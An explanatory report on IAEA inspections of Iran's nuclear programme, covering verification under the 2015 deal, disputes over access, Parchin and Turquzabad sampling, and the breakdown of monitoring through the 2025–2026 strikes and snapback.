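The last quarterly report of this period came out on 24 May 2018, two weeks after the United States had announced its withdrawal. Its main findings, from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), were:

- Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant.
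- It had not enriched uranium above 3.67 percent.
- Its stock contained 123.9 kg of enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg.
- It had enriched no uranium at Fordow.
- It had made rotors only from carbon fibre that the agency had tested.

The figures for Fordow show how detailed the counting was. The limit there was 1,044 centrifuges, and inspectors found that many: 1,020 in six cascades, five in a small test arrangement, one standing alone and 18 in storage.

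The IAEA also used Modified Code 3.1, the rule requiring early notice of new facilities. In January 2018 it asked Iran about its plans for nuclear-powered ships, which matter because some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium. The agency reminded Iran that the rule would apply to any facility Iran had decided to build for the ships. Iran replied in April that no facility would be involved for the first five years.

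Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council in 2018 that the IAEA had reported 11 times that Iran was implementing its commitments, and she spoke of Iran's "continued adherence" (*Security Council Briefing on the Fifth Report*). Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, had been more careful about what such reports meant. He said at Harvard in November 2017 that the agency verified facts, while the parties to the deal would interpret the deal and "pass judgement on compliance" (USIP, *IAEA Director General on Iran Nuclear Deal*, which has the full speech).

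The reports support a strong conclusion about the declared plants but a weaker one about the rest of the country. In May 2018 the agency again confirmed that Iran had not diverted any declared nuclear material, but said only that its evaluations of whether Iran had undeclared material or activities "remained ongoing". It also noted that "timely and proactive cooperation" over visits under the protocol would increase confidence, which suggests that Iran had not always been prompt.

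Critics complained that the agency's reports contained too little detail. *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in early 2017, argued that governments could not judge compliance without more information. Amano said the agency had reported in more detail before the deal because Iran had then been violating UN resolutions. The criticism was reasonable. In November 2016 the agency reported only that the uranium stockpile was below the limit. By May 2018 it was publishing the amount to a tenth of a kilogram, and nothing suggests that this harmed Iran.

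The parties still had disagreements during the period of compliance. Hinderstein (2025) writes in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks* that differences came up almost daily and required consultations, legal opinions and new negotiations.

### The two heavy-water overruns

Iran had to offer for export any heavy water above 130 tonnes, the amount it was estimated to need until the rebuilt Arak reactor came into service. It went slightly over this amount twice.

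| Date | Heavy water in Iran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2016 | 130.9 tonnes | Iran had already prepared 20 tonnes for export, and shipped it on 24 February. |
| 30 August 2016 | 126.5 tonnes | |
| 25 October 2016 | 130.0 tonnes | Amano expressed concern to Iran on 2 November. |
| 8 November 2016 | 130.1 tonnes | Iran shipped 11 tonnes on 19 November. |
| 14 February 2017 | 124.2 tonnes | |
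| 6 May 2018 | 120.3 tonnes | |

After the first heavy-water overrun, an American official quoted by Reuters and then Rudaw said that Iran had made "no effort to hide anything". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, objected in *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) that the agency had reported the problem solved before verifying how much had left the country. But inspectors had measured and sealed the 20 tonnes before shipment, according to the IAEA's February 2016 report, so only the arrival remained to be checked.

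The second overrun was smaller but is harder to excuse, because it was predictable. Iran's plant could make about 20 tonnes a year. The country had 126.5 tonnes in stock at the end of August, according to the IAEA, so it was on course to reach 130 tonnes by about the beginning of November. Iran let this happen and offered to export five tonnes only after Amano had raised the matter, then added six more. This time inspectors sealed the cargo before it left and measured it again at its destination on 6 December, as the IAEA's update of that day records.

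The Institute for Science and International Security argued that the 11 tonnes stored abroad still counted because Iran owned them, which would bring Iran's total to 135.2 tonnes in February 2017. The deal's text partly supports this view, because it refers to delivering the excess to an "international buyer", and shipping it to storage abroad is not a sale.

The heavy-water overruns did not bring Iran closer to a bomb, because it had no working reactor that could have used the heavy water to make plutonium in quantity. They are better evidence about the monitoring, since inspectors detected an excess of less than 0.1 percent and Iran corrected it within two weeks without anyone starting the formal dispute procedure. Iran also learned that it could briefly exceed a limit with few consequences.

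### What the monitoring cost

The IAEA estimated the extra cost of the protocol and the deal's monitoring at €9.2 million a year. *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put this at about $10 million. That was about 7 percent of the IAEA's 2015 safeguards budget for the whole world, which was $144.2 million according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2016).

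Iran was expensive to inspect even before the deal. Hibbs and Persbo put the cost at about €12 million in 2013, more than for any country except Japan. Monitoring the interim agreement and preparing for the full deal cost another €15.2 million, nearly all of which came from voluntary contributions by 31 states.

In 2016, voluntary contributions paid for all of the extra €9.2 million. The agency planned to move the cost of the protocol and the inspectors into its regular budget, to which every member state must contribute. By 2018, the regular budget covered €4.1 million, made up of the full €3 million for the protocol and half of the €2.2 million for inspectors. The other €5.1 million, which included the equipment and other work specific to the deal, still depended on voluntary contributions.

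The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reported that many people assumed the United States would pay if nobody else did. It warned that conspicuous American funding would make non-proliferation look like the concern of a few rich powers. The agency was also short of staff. Its Iran task force was to have 70 professionals, 45 of them inspectors, and the agency planned to transfer 18 experienced inspectors from its work in other countries. New inspectors take time to train, so for the first years the closer monitoring of Iran left fewer experienced inspectors for other countries.

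## Getting inspectors into undeclared and military sites

Seals and cameras work only in places inspectors know about. If Iran had built a secret enrichment plant or gone back to designing a warhead, it would have done so somewhere else, quite possibly on a military base. The deal therefore needed a way to get inspectors into places Iran had not declared and might not want to open.

### The 24-day procedure

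The IAEA could already seek a special inspection under the safeguards agreement, or request a visit to an undeclared location under the Additional Protocol with at least 24 hours' notice. *Inspections and Monitoring* explains that neither agreement sets a deadline for settling the dispute if the state does not let inspectors in. Section Q of the deal's Annex I added such a deadline, in a provision that was set to last 15 years. The older rights remained, so inspectors could try the protocol first and turn to Section Q if Iran stalled.

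The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* required the agency to ask Iran for an explanation before requesting access to a site Iran had not declared. The agency had to tell Iran why it suspected undeclared nuclear work there, or anything else inconsistent with the deal. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, giving its reasons in writing along with the relevant information. Iran could propose another way of settling the concern, and the agency had to consider the proposal promptly.

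Suppose that the IAEA had raised a suspicion on 8 May 2017 and requested access four weeks later:

| Day | Date in 2017 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| | 8 May | The IAEA explains its concern and asks for clarification. Iran has no deadline for answering. |
| 0 | 5 June | The IAEA requests access. |
| 14 | 19 June | Iran and the IAEA have not agreed on a visit or an alternative, so the Joint Commission takes up the case. |
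| 21 | 26 June | The last day for the Joint Commission to advise on what Iran must do. |
| 24 | 29 June | The last day for Iran to do it. |

In this example Iran would have had 52 days from the first question, because the 24 days start only with the request for access. If Iran had still refused, another party could have begun the process that led to snapback. The full process would have taken another 65 days, so the old sanctions would have returned on 2 September. A government that bypassed the Joint Commission and went straight to the Security Council could have cut those 65 days to about 30.

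Critics wanted inspections at any time and in any place, and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, seemed to promise them in April 2015. American officials later said that only a military occupation makes such inspections possible, and Hibbs and Persbo agreed. The IAEA had come close to that level of access in Iraq after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, but Iran had not lost a war and was negotiating.

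### Why Iran, Russia and China could not block access

The Joint Commission made most decisions by consensus, but five of its eight votes were enough to decide an access dispute, so Iran alone could not veto a visit. Annex IV, published by the EEAS, set no quorum, so no member could prevent a decision by staying away. It also required the commission to meet within three days of a request. The European Union's representative could vote on access but not on sales in the procurement channel.

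Iran, Russia and China had three votes between them. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the European Union had the five votes needed to get inspectors in, but only if they all agreed. One doubtful European government could therefore have stopped a visit unless Russia or China voted for it.

When the United States left the deal in May 2018, it gave up its vote. Annex IV has no rule for lowering the voting threshold when a member leaves, so the threshold stayed at five votes. The Europeans had four and needed Russia or China for the fifth. The withdrawal let Iran, Russia and China jointly block access, a power the negotiators had denied them.

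Even five votes on the commission could not force Iran to admit inspectors. The commission would "advise" on the necessary means, and Iran "would implement" them within three days. If Iran did not, the other parties could only threaten to restore sanctions.

By 3 October 2017 the IAEA had not taken any access dispute to the Joint Commission, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), which saw this as a strong sign that the agency was getting the access it requested. In late September Amano had also said that short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol were going smoothly. But this is little evidence of access to military sites. That August, senior Revolutionary Guards officers had publicly ruled out any inspection of those sites, as quoted in MEMRI's *The JCPOA's Inspection Procedure Precludes Actual Inspection And Proof Of Violations*. Amano answered that the agency did not distinguish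 between military and civilian locations. The officers may have been bluffing, since Iran had let inspectors onto military sites a few times before the deal, but nobody used Section Q to test their refusal.

### What sampling could find after 24 days

The main objection to the procedure was that Iran could clean a site before inspectors arrived. Whether it could do so depended on what it had been doing there.

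Traces of uranium are very hard to remove from a site. Inspectors wipe walls, floors, drains and machinery with small squares of fabric and send them to laboratories. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, wrote for the Arms Control Association that these laboratories can detect nuclear material at the level of nanograms, or billionths of a gram. One nanogram of uranium contains about 2.5 trillion atoms. Rauf thought no state could be confident of having erased every trace.

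Two earlier cases in Iran had opposite results. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to clean the Kalaye Electric Company, where it had done centrifuge research, before inspectors took samples. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. At Lavisan-Shian, which Western governments suspected of housing research on centrifuges and weapons, Iran bulldozed the buildings and put in a garden and a playground before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors found no trace of nuclear activity there.

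Olli Heinonen, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that a 24-day delay would help Iran cheat at small facilities. According to Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, he recalled that Iran had refurbished and repainted two suspect sites before inspections. Hibbs and Persbo partly agreed, saying that Iran could remove a few centrifuges that had never held uranium and leave no traces for swipe samples to detect, although satellites or spies might notice the rush to clear the building.

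So the objection is weak for an enrichment plant, which Iran could neither dismantle nor decontaminate in 24 days, or even in 52. It is strong for work that needs no uranium, such as testing explosives, though the number of days hardly matters for computer modelling. A faster procedure would have helped most with explosives tests, but inspectors would still have needed someone to tell them which building to visit.

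### Section T and the IAEA's authority

Much of the work that leaves no uranium behind is work on the bomb itself. Section T of Annex I banned four kinds of it:

- computer models that simulate a nuclear explosive device
- systems that set off explosives at many points at once, which an implosion bomb uses to squeeze its core
- special cameras and flash X-ray equipment for recording such explosions
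- neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start the chain reaction

The second and third have civilian and conventional military uses, so the Joint Commission could approve them for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. Unlike the enrichment limits, the ban had no end date. It was also new, because the IAEA had usually considered its authority over weapons research limited unless the research was linked to nuclear material.

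However, Section T does not mention the IAEA. Russia argued that the agency therefore had no authority to verify it, while the agency and Western governments disagreed. In September 2017 Amano told Reuters that "our tools are limited", as reported in Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). He pointed out that Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such promise in Section T.

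Russia's legal argument is the weaker one. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) cites the deal, Resolution 2231 and an IAEA board resolution, all of which gave the agency the job of monitoring Iran's nuclear commitments in general. Section Q also covers "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", which clearly include the explosives work banned by Section T. The agency reported in August 2017 that it was verifying Section T.

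The practical question was harder because inspectors had no list of high-speed cameras and detonation systems to check, whereas for centrifuge rotors they had started with a list from Iran and counted what was on it. Albright and Heinonen, in a paper reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal*, complained that the agency had made "at best a general statement" about its work on Section T, and argued that verifying the ban required access to military sites.

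The IAEA's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare its past work and relevant equipment, and they wanted an agreed specification of the equipment that would cause concern. Blanc, who had moved to the Carnegie Endowment, opposed both. He expected any declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and he feared that a precise specification would in effect permit Iran to use equipment just below the threshold. By his account, the agency thought it could do 90 to 95 percent of the work under the Additional Protocol, and no case from the remaining 5 to 10 percent had come up yet.

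Blanc is persuasive about the specification but less so about the declaration. Even a false list helps inspectors, because if they find a camera that is not on it, they can show that the state's declaration was false. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, which defended the deal, also said a declaration would be valuable, but that the ban's breadth helped compensate for the lack of one. Possessing a detonation system without approval was a breach, so Iran could not excuse one by saying it was for its missile programme. But someone still had to find the system, and Brookings expected most of the evidence to come from intelligence agencies.

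### The roadmap of 2015

Iran was unlikely to list its equipment for weapons research, because it denied ever having done such research. In November 2011, the IAEA had set out its evidence that Iran had, in an annex covering 12 areas from detonators to fitting a warhead on a missile. Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without agreeing even on how to discuss that evidence.

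On 14 July 2015, the day of the deal, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a roadmap for finishing the inquiry. Iran would send written explanations by 15 August, the agency would reply with questions by 15 September, and experts would meet in Tehran. All these steps would be complete by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

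The parties tied sanctions relief to these steps, but not to truthful answers. Under Section M of Annex I, Iran had to complete the activities in the roadmap. In the main text, the six powers promised in advance to propose a resolution to the IAEA's board "with a view to closing the issue". Iran therefore had a strong incentive to attend every meeting but little to admit anything. Inspectors also had fewer powers than they would a few months later, because Iran did not resume applying the Additional Protocol until January 2016.

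### Sampling at Parchin

The most disputed part of the roadmap concerned Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), member states had supplied information that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber that could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives. Weapons designers can use such a chamber to test how a mock bomb core behaves when explosives compress it.

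The agency asked to see the building in February 2012. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed workers covering it, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five structures nearby and scraping away the soil. Inspectors got their samples in September 2015, but Iranian staff took the swipes. Amano and his deputy, Tero Varjoranta, entered the building on 20 September and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

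Heinonen objected that he knew of no other country that had been allowed to take its own samples while under investigation for nuclear weapons work. Varjoranta, quoted in Associated Press' *UN agency*, replied that the agency had let states take the samples more than 40 times. At Parchin it had agreed on the sampling points and monitored the work with video, still cameras and satellite positioning. Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, vouched for the samples' authenticity.

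The two men were partly addressing different questions, since a procedure can be routine in general and still be unprecedented in a weapons inquiry. Rauf offered a better defence. He argued that Iranians could take samples without spoiling them if inspectors watched in person and supplied and sealed the bags themselves. This even had an advantage, he said, because inspectors sometimes carry traces of uranium on their clothes from other sites. But Rauf was writing before the sampling, and he defended a stricter arrangement than the one the agency used. An Iranian spokesman said that no IAEA experts had been present, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the work from elsewhere.

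The results did not help Iran, which is some evidence that the samples were genuine. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories found no trace of such chemicals or of explosives. They did find two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, which the agency judged too few to show a connection with nuclear material. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building and that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" verification.

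In FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), Heinonen made the stronger criticism that inspectors usually take more samples when one is inconclusive, yet none of the agency's next three reports mentioned resampling or a request for an explanation. The cameras at Parchin do not address this criticism. The agency had a deadline for its assessment, but the safeguards agreement would have allowed it to keep asking about the particles afterwards.

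### The final assessment

Amano delivered the assessment on 2 December 2015. The agency found that Iran had coordinated a range of work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some of it continued later, including computer modelling between 2005 and 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to any of this work.

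Iran denied that the coordinated programme, known as the AMAD Plan, had existed. In several areas, including preparations for a test explosion, the agency had received no new information since 2011. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* criticised the agency for merely repeating its old evidence in most of the 12 areas. But the findings largely matched American intelligence, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* notes.

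On 15 December the IAEA's board noted that Iran and the agency had kept to the schedule, then closed its consideration of the matter. The agency stood by its formal conclusion that Iran had run a weapons effort, and Iran still denied it, but the deal could take effect a month later.

There would probably have been no deal if the powers had insisted on a confession. Iran's leaders would have had to contradict years of public statements, and the enrichment limits would have been delayed while they decided whether to do so. But without a confession, inspectors lost the chance to interview the people who had done the work and to find out what had happened to their equipment and records. They would have needed this information to make Section T enforceable.

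### The archive and Turquzabad

Iran had kept many of the records. In January 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of documents from Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced this on 30 April, eight days before the United States left the deal. *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) used documents and photographs from the archive to describe explosives testing at Parchin before 2004 as part of nuclear weapons development. The day after Netanyahu's announcement, the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings.

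The archive broadly confirmed those findings, since it also described a coordinated programme running in 2003. It contradicted Iran's denials and gave inspectors details they could check on site. Israel opposed the deal and chose what to release, so the documents alone would have left room for doubt.

One of the places to check was a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Netanyahu identified it publicly in September 2018, and inspectors took samples there in February 2019. Iran had emptied it by then, but the samples contained processed particles of natural uranium, which Iran "could not credibly explain", according to Schiff. As at Kalaye, months of warning had not been enough for Iran to remove the traces.

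The inquiry grew to include three more undeclared places: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. In its 2015 assessment, the agency had already linked Marivan to a large explosives experiment in 2003. When inspectors asked to visit Varamin and Marivan in January 2020, Iran refused. It relented in late August, after the IAEA's board called on it to cooperate. Samples from both places contained processed uranium. The dispute lasted about seven months, nearly nine times as long as Section Q allowed. The agency had made its requests under the Additional Protocol, which has no deadline. By then, the Europeans could not have won a Section Q vote without Russia or China.

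In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had worked with uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian, where inspectors had found nothing in 2004. From 2009 to 2018 it had kept leftover nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad. The agency could not establish where the material had gone. It had already stopped treating Marivan as an open question because Iran had offered a possible explanation for the uranium there, but it still believed that Iran had tested explosives at the site.

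### Whether the system failed

For more than two years after the deal took effect, inspectors spent thousands of days in Iran without finding the archive or the warehouse on the outskirts of Tehran. The agency had closed its 2015 investigation into past weapons work without knowing about uranium that Iran had never declared. Critics can fairly call that a failure of the investigation.

The Turquzabad case is less clearly a failure of the deal's monitoring. The monitoring was not designed to search for old papers and equipment, and the uranium found there came from a programme that had ended years earlier. No later inquiry found that Iran had secretly enriched uranium while it was keeping to the deal. *Inspections and Monitoring* predicted in 2015 that intelligence agencies would be most likely to find hidden sites, as they had found Natanz and Fordow, and that inspectors would follow up their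 leads.

Turquzabad roughly followed this pattern. Israel could say where to look, but neutral countries would not have accepted evidence from a government hostile to Iran. Once the IAEA knew the address, it could produce evidence they would accept. The arrangement still depends on a government being willing to share what it knows. Section Q required the agency to give Iran its reasons and relevant information, which might expose a source. A government may also prefer to keep watching a hidden site or to sabotage it.

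Inspectors had much less success getting Iran to explain what they found. They had proof of undeclared uranium in 2019 and still could not account for it six years later. Iran was the party that knew where the material had gone, so more intelligence would not have solved this. Sanctions were meant to make Iran explain, but the United States had already reimposed its own, so Iran had little relief left to lose.

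Schiff wants any new agreement to name the suspect sites from the start, so that inspectors do not have to argue over whether they have reasonable grounds for each visit. Her list includes Mojdeh, where the successor to the AMAD Plan had its headquarters, and Taleghan 2, a building at Parchin. Iran would have to accept those visits before it received the main sanctions relief.

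## How the arrangement came apart after 2018

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, and inspectors kept full access for nearly three years. The limits and the means of checking them then disappeared separately, in stages.

| Date | What happened | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | Nothing |
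| July 2019 to January 2020 | Iran abandons the limits on enrichment | Nothing |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol, Modified Code 3.1 and the deal's own measures | Visits to undeclared places, early notice of new plants, access to centrifuge workshops |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the deal's remaining cameras | Any continuing record of centrifuge production |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb the enrichment plants | Access to nearly all the enriched uranium |
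| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | Access to every other facility except Bushehr |

### Breaches in front of the inspectors

President Trump objected that the main limits would expire within 15 years, that inspections were too weak, and that the deal ignored the armed groups Iran supports, as Schiff recounts. By November 2018 American sanctions were back in force. Iran waited for the Europeans to make up for the lost trade, but they could not.

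On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would drop its commitments in steps 60 days apart unless the remaining parties restored its oil and banking business. In July it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. In the autumn it exceeded the limits on centrifuge research and resumed enriching uranium at Fordow. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges but would keep cooperating with the IAEA.

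Iran justified each step by citing the clause that let it stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Inspectors measured every breach, so other governments could see how far Iran had gone and that it was moving slowly. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Security Council.

### The American attempt at snapback

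The UN arms restrictions on Iran were due to end in October 2020. On 14 August that year, the UN Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend them, with only the Dominican Republic voting with the United States. Six days later, the United States notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran, a step that was supposed to start a 30-day countdown to the return of the old sanctions.

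The United States argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's other 14 members replied that a state that had left the deal could not use its remedies. The Council's president declined to act on the notification, and the Council never voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. In September the Trump administration declared that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

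The drafters had made sure that no veto could stop snapback, but the attempt failed without one because the other members treated the notification as invalid. The resolution gave no one the authority to decide whether it was valid.

### The recordings Iran kept

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the defence ministry scientist whom the UN Security Council had put under sanctions in 2007. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, and to end the extra inspections unless the other side lifted sanctions on Iran's oil and banking. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April.

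Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano as head of the IAEA, flew to Tehran two days before the inspections were due to end. He and the Iranians agreed on a stopgap in which Iran would leave the agency's cameras and other instruments running at the places inspectors could no longer visit, but would keep the recordings. Iran would hand them over if sanctions relief came within three months and delete them otherwise.

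The arrangement let Iran withhold the recordings while it negotiated with the new American administration, and the agency could have watched them later to fill in the missing months. But the sanctions relief did not come. Iran and the agency extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June 2021, after which Iran neither released the recordings nor renewed its promise. In September it let technicians service the cameras and replace their memory cards, which stayed in Iran under seal. By then saboteurs had attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and the recording from one wrecked camera was missing.

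In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran over the uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran took down the deal's remaining cameras. The stopgap had kept them recording for 16 months. Until they were removed, Iran could still have filled most of the gaps in the record by releasing the stored recordings, but afterwards its workshops made centrifuges without being filmed.

The safeguards agreement remained in force and still covered Iran's uranium. Inspectors kept measuring what the declared plants produced while Iran built up its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The deal's limits no longer held and inspectors could no longer check centrifuge production, but in early June 2025 the agency still had a good account of Iran's declared uranium.

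### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors visit immediately. They planned to go on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

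As the strikes began, Iran also told the agency that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and would explain them in due time (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). This may mean that Iran had moved some uranium or centrifuges before the strikes.

### The European snapback

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They could not wait long, because snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day (resolution reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

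This time the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. A draft to do so received four votes in favour and nine against on 19 September, with two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. Each draft needed nine votes in favour to pass. The old sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments. On 18 October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue had ended with it. The following February, Iran told the IAEA that measures based on snapback were "null and void".

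The Europeans have the stronger case under the resolution's text. The resolution only "encourages" parties to use the dispute procedure, which the Europeans had opened in 2020, and unlike the United States, they had never left the deal. It is more debatable whether they had kept their own commitments under the deal, but snapback required only that the complaining state believe there was significant non-performance. However, enforcing the restored sanctions depends on Russia and China, which both objected to restoring them and both trade with Iran.

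The six Security Council resolutions came back into force by default, without the Council adopting anything. The IAEA's board accepted in November 2025 that they applied again. But in September 2026 the three European countries and the United States told the board that the Council had "decided to reinstate" them (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

In the Western view, Iran is again bound to suspend all enrichment, a demand the negotiators of 2015 had dropped in exchange for limits they could check. The IAEA again has the job of verifying the suspension, but it has reported that it cannot, because it has had no access to any of Iran's four declared enrichment plants since the sanctions returned.

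### The Cairo agreement

On 9 September 2025, during the snapback countdown, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran was to report what had happened to the bombed plants and the uranium in them.

Iran never provided that report. It declared the agreement void after the sanctions returned and gave formal notice on 20 November, the same day the IAEA's board asked the agency to report on the reinstated resolutions. Araghchi said the board's resolution had "disrupted" cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

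Inspectors still had access to the undamaged sites, where they carried out ten inspections in October and November 2025. They continued over the winter, after Iran had ended the Cairo agreement. By 27 February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the bombing had spared. The exception was Karun, a power plant in early construction with no nuclear material. They had seen none of the bombed sites. The safeguards agreement was still working in part, at reactors, laboratories and a waste store that mattered much less than Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

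### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met through mediators on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present as a technical adviser. On 26 February Iran reportedly offered to pause enrichment for several years and then enrich only to fuel certain planned research reactors, without accumulating enriched gas and under broad IAEA oversight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* attributes this account to officials who knew the proposal, but the association had not seen the document.

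Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, and the IAEA stopped its inspections again. Satellite images in March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak. A strike at Bushehr damaged a structure about 350 metres from a running power reactor.

Because of the war, inspectors also lost the access they had regained. In February the IAEA could still confirm that two facilities equipped to handle irradiated material had not been separating plutonium at the end of December. By 4 June it could no longer do so, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors were back at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June but had received no information about any other facility.

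### The memorandum and its 60 days

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated talks on a memorandum of understanding. Its prime minister announced the agreement on 14 June 2026. On 17 June, Trump signed it in Versailles and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026).

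Some sources give other dates. Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) gives 18 June, which may reflect the time difference. A photo caption in Schiff's article mentions a signing ceremony at Bürgenstock in Switzerland on 23 June, but the document was already public by then. The Bürgenstock meeting concerned the next steps, and mediators announced on 22 June that the two sides had agreed on a path to a final deal, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say*.

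In the memorandum, Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. The United States promised to end all sanctions, including those at the UN. The two countries left enrichment for a final deal, to be negotiated "in maximum 60 days extendable with mutual consent".

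The two governments disagreed about inspections almost at once. Vice President JD Vance said at Bürgenstock that Iran had agreed to let inspectors back, "maybe as soon as today". Hours later Iran's foreign ministry said it had made no new nuclear commitments (Al-Monitor, 2026). Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that on 24 June Grossi still expected inspections to go ahead and was working out the details. Inspectors did not enter any facility until mid-September.

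The ceasefire had broken down by the end of June, when the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July to discuss carrying out the memorandum. American forces struck Iran on 7 and 8 July, and Trump said on 8 July that the memorandum "is over". American forces then struck Iran on 13 consecutive nights from 11 July.

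The 60 days after the signing ended on 16 August, or on 17 August by most news agencies' count. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reported that neither side had announced an extension and that talks on a final deal had never begun. Iran's foreign ministry denied that the memorandum had set it a mandatory deadline (Prensa Latina's *Iran denies memorandum with US establishes 60-day deadline* (2026)). The text did allow extensions, but only if both governments agreed. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* cited a report on the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that the two governments had extended the ceasefire. Even if they had, the extension produced no nuclear deal. By 19 November the talks were deadlocked, Reuters reported.

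### What inspectors know in December 2026

In its latest quarterly report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was, how much of it survived, or whether Iran was enriching more. The best available figures are for 13 June 2025. The table covers uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The last column is calculated from the top of each enrichment range.

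| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
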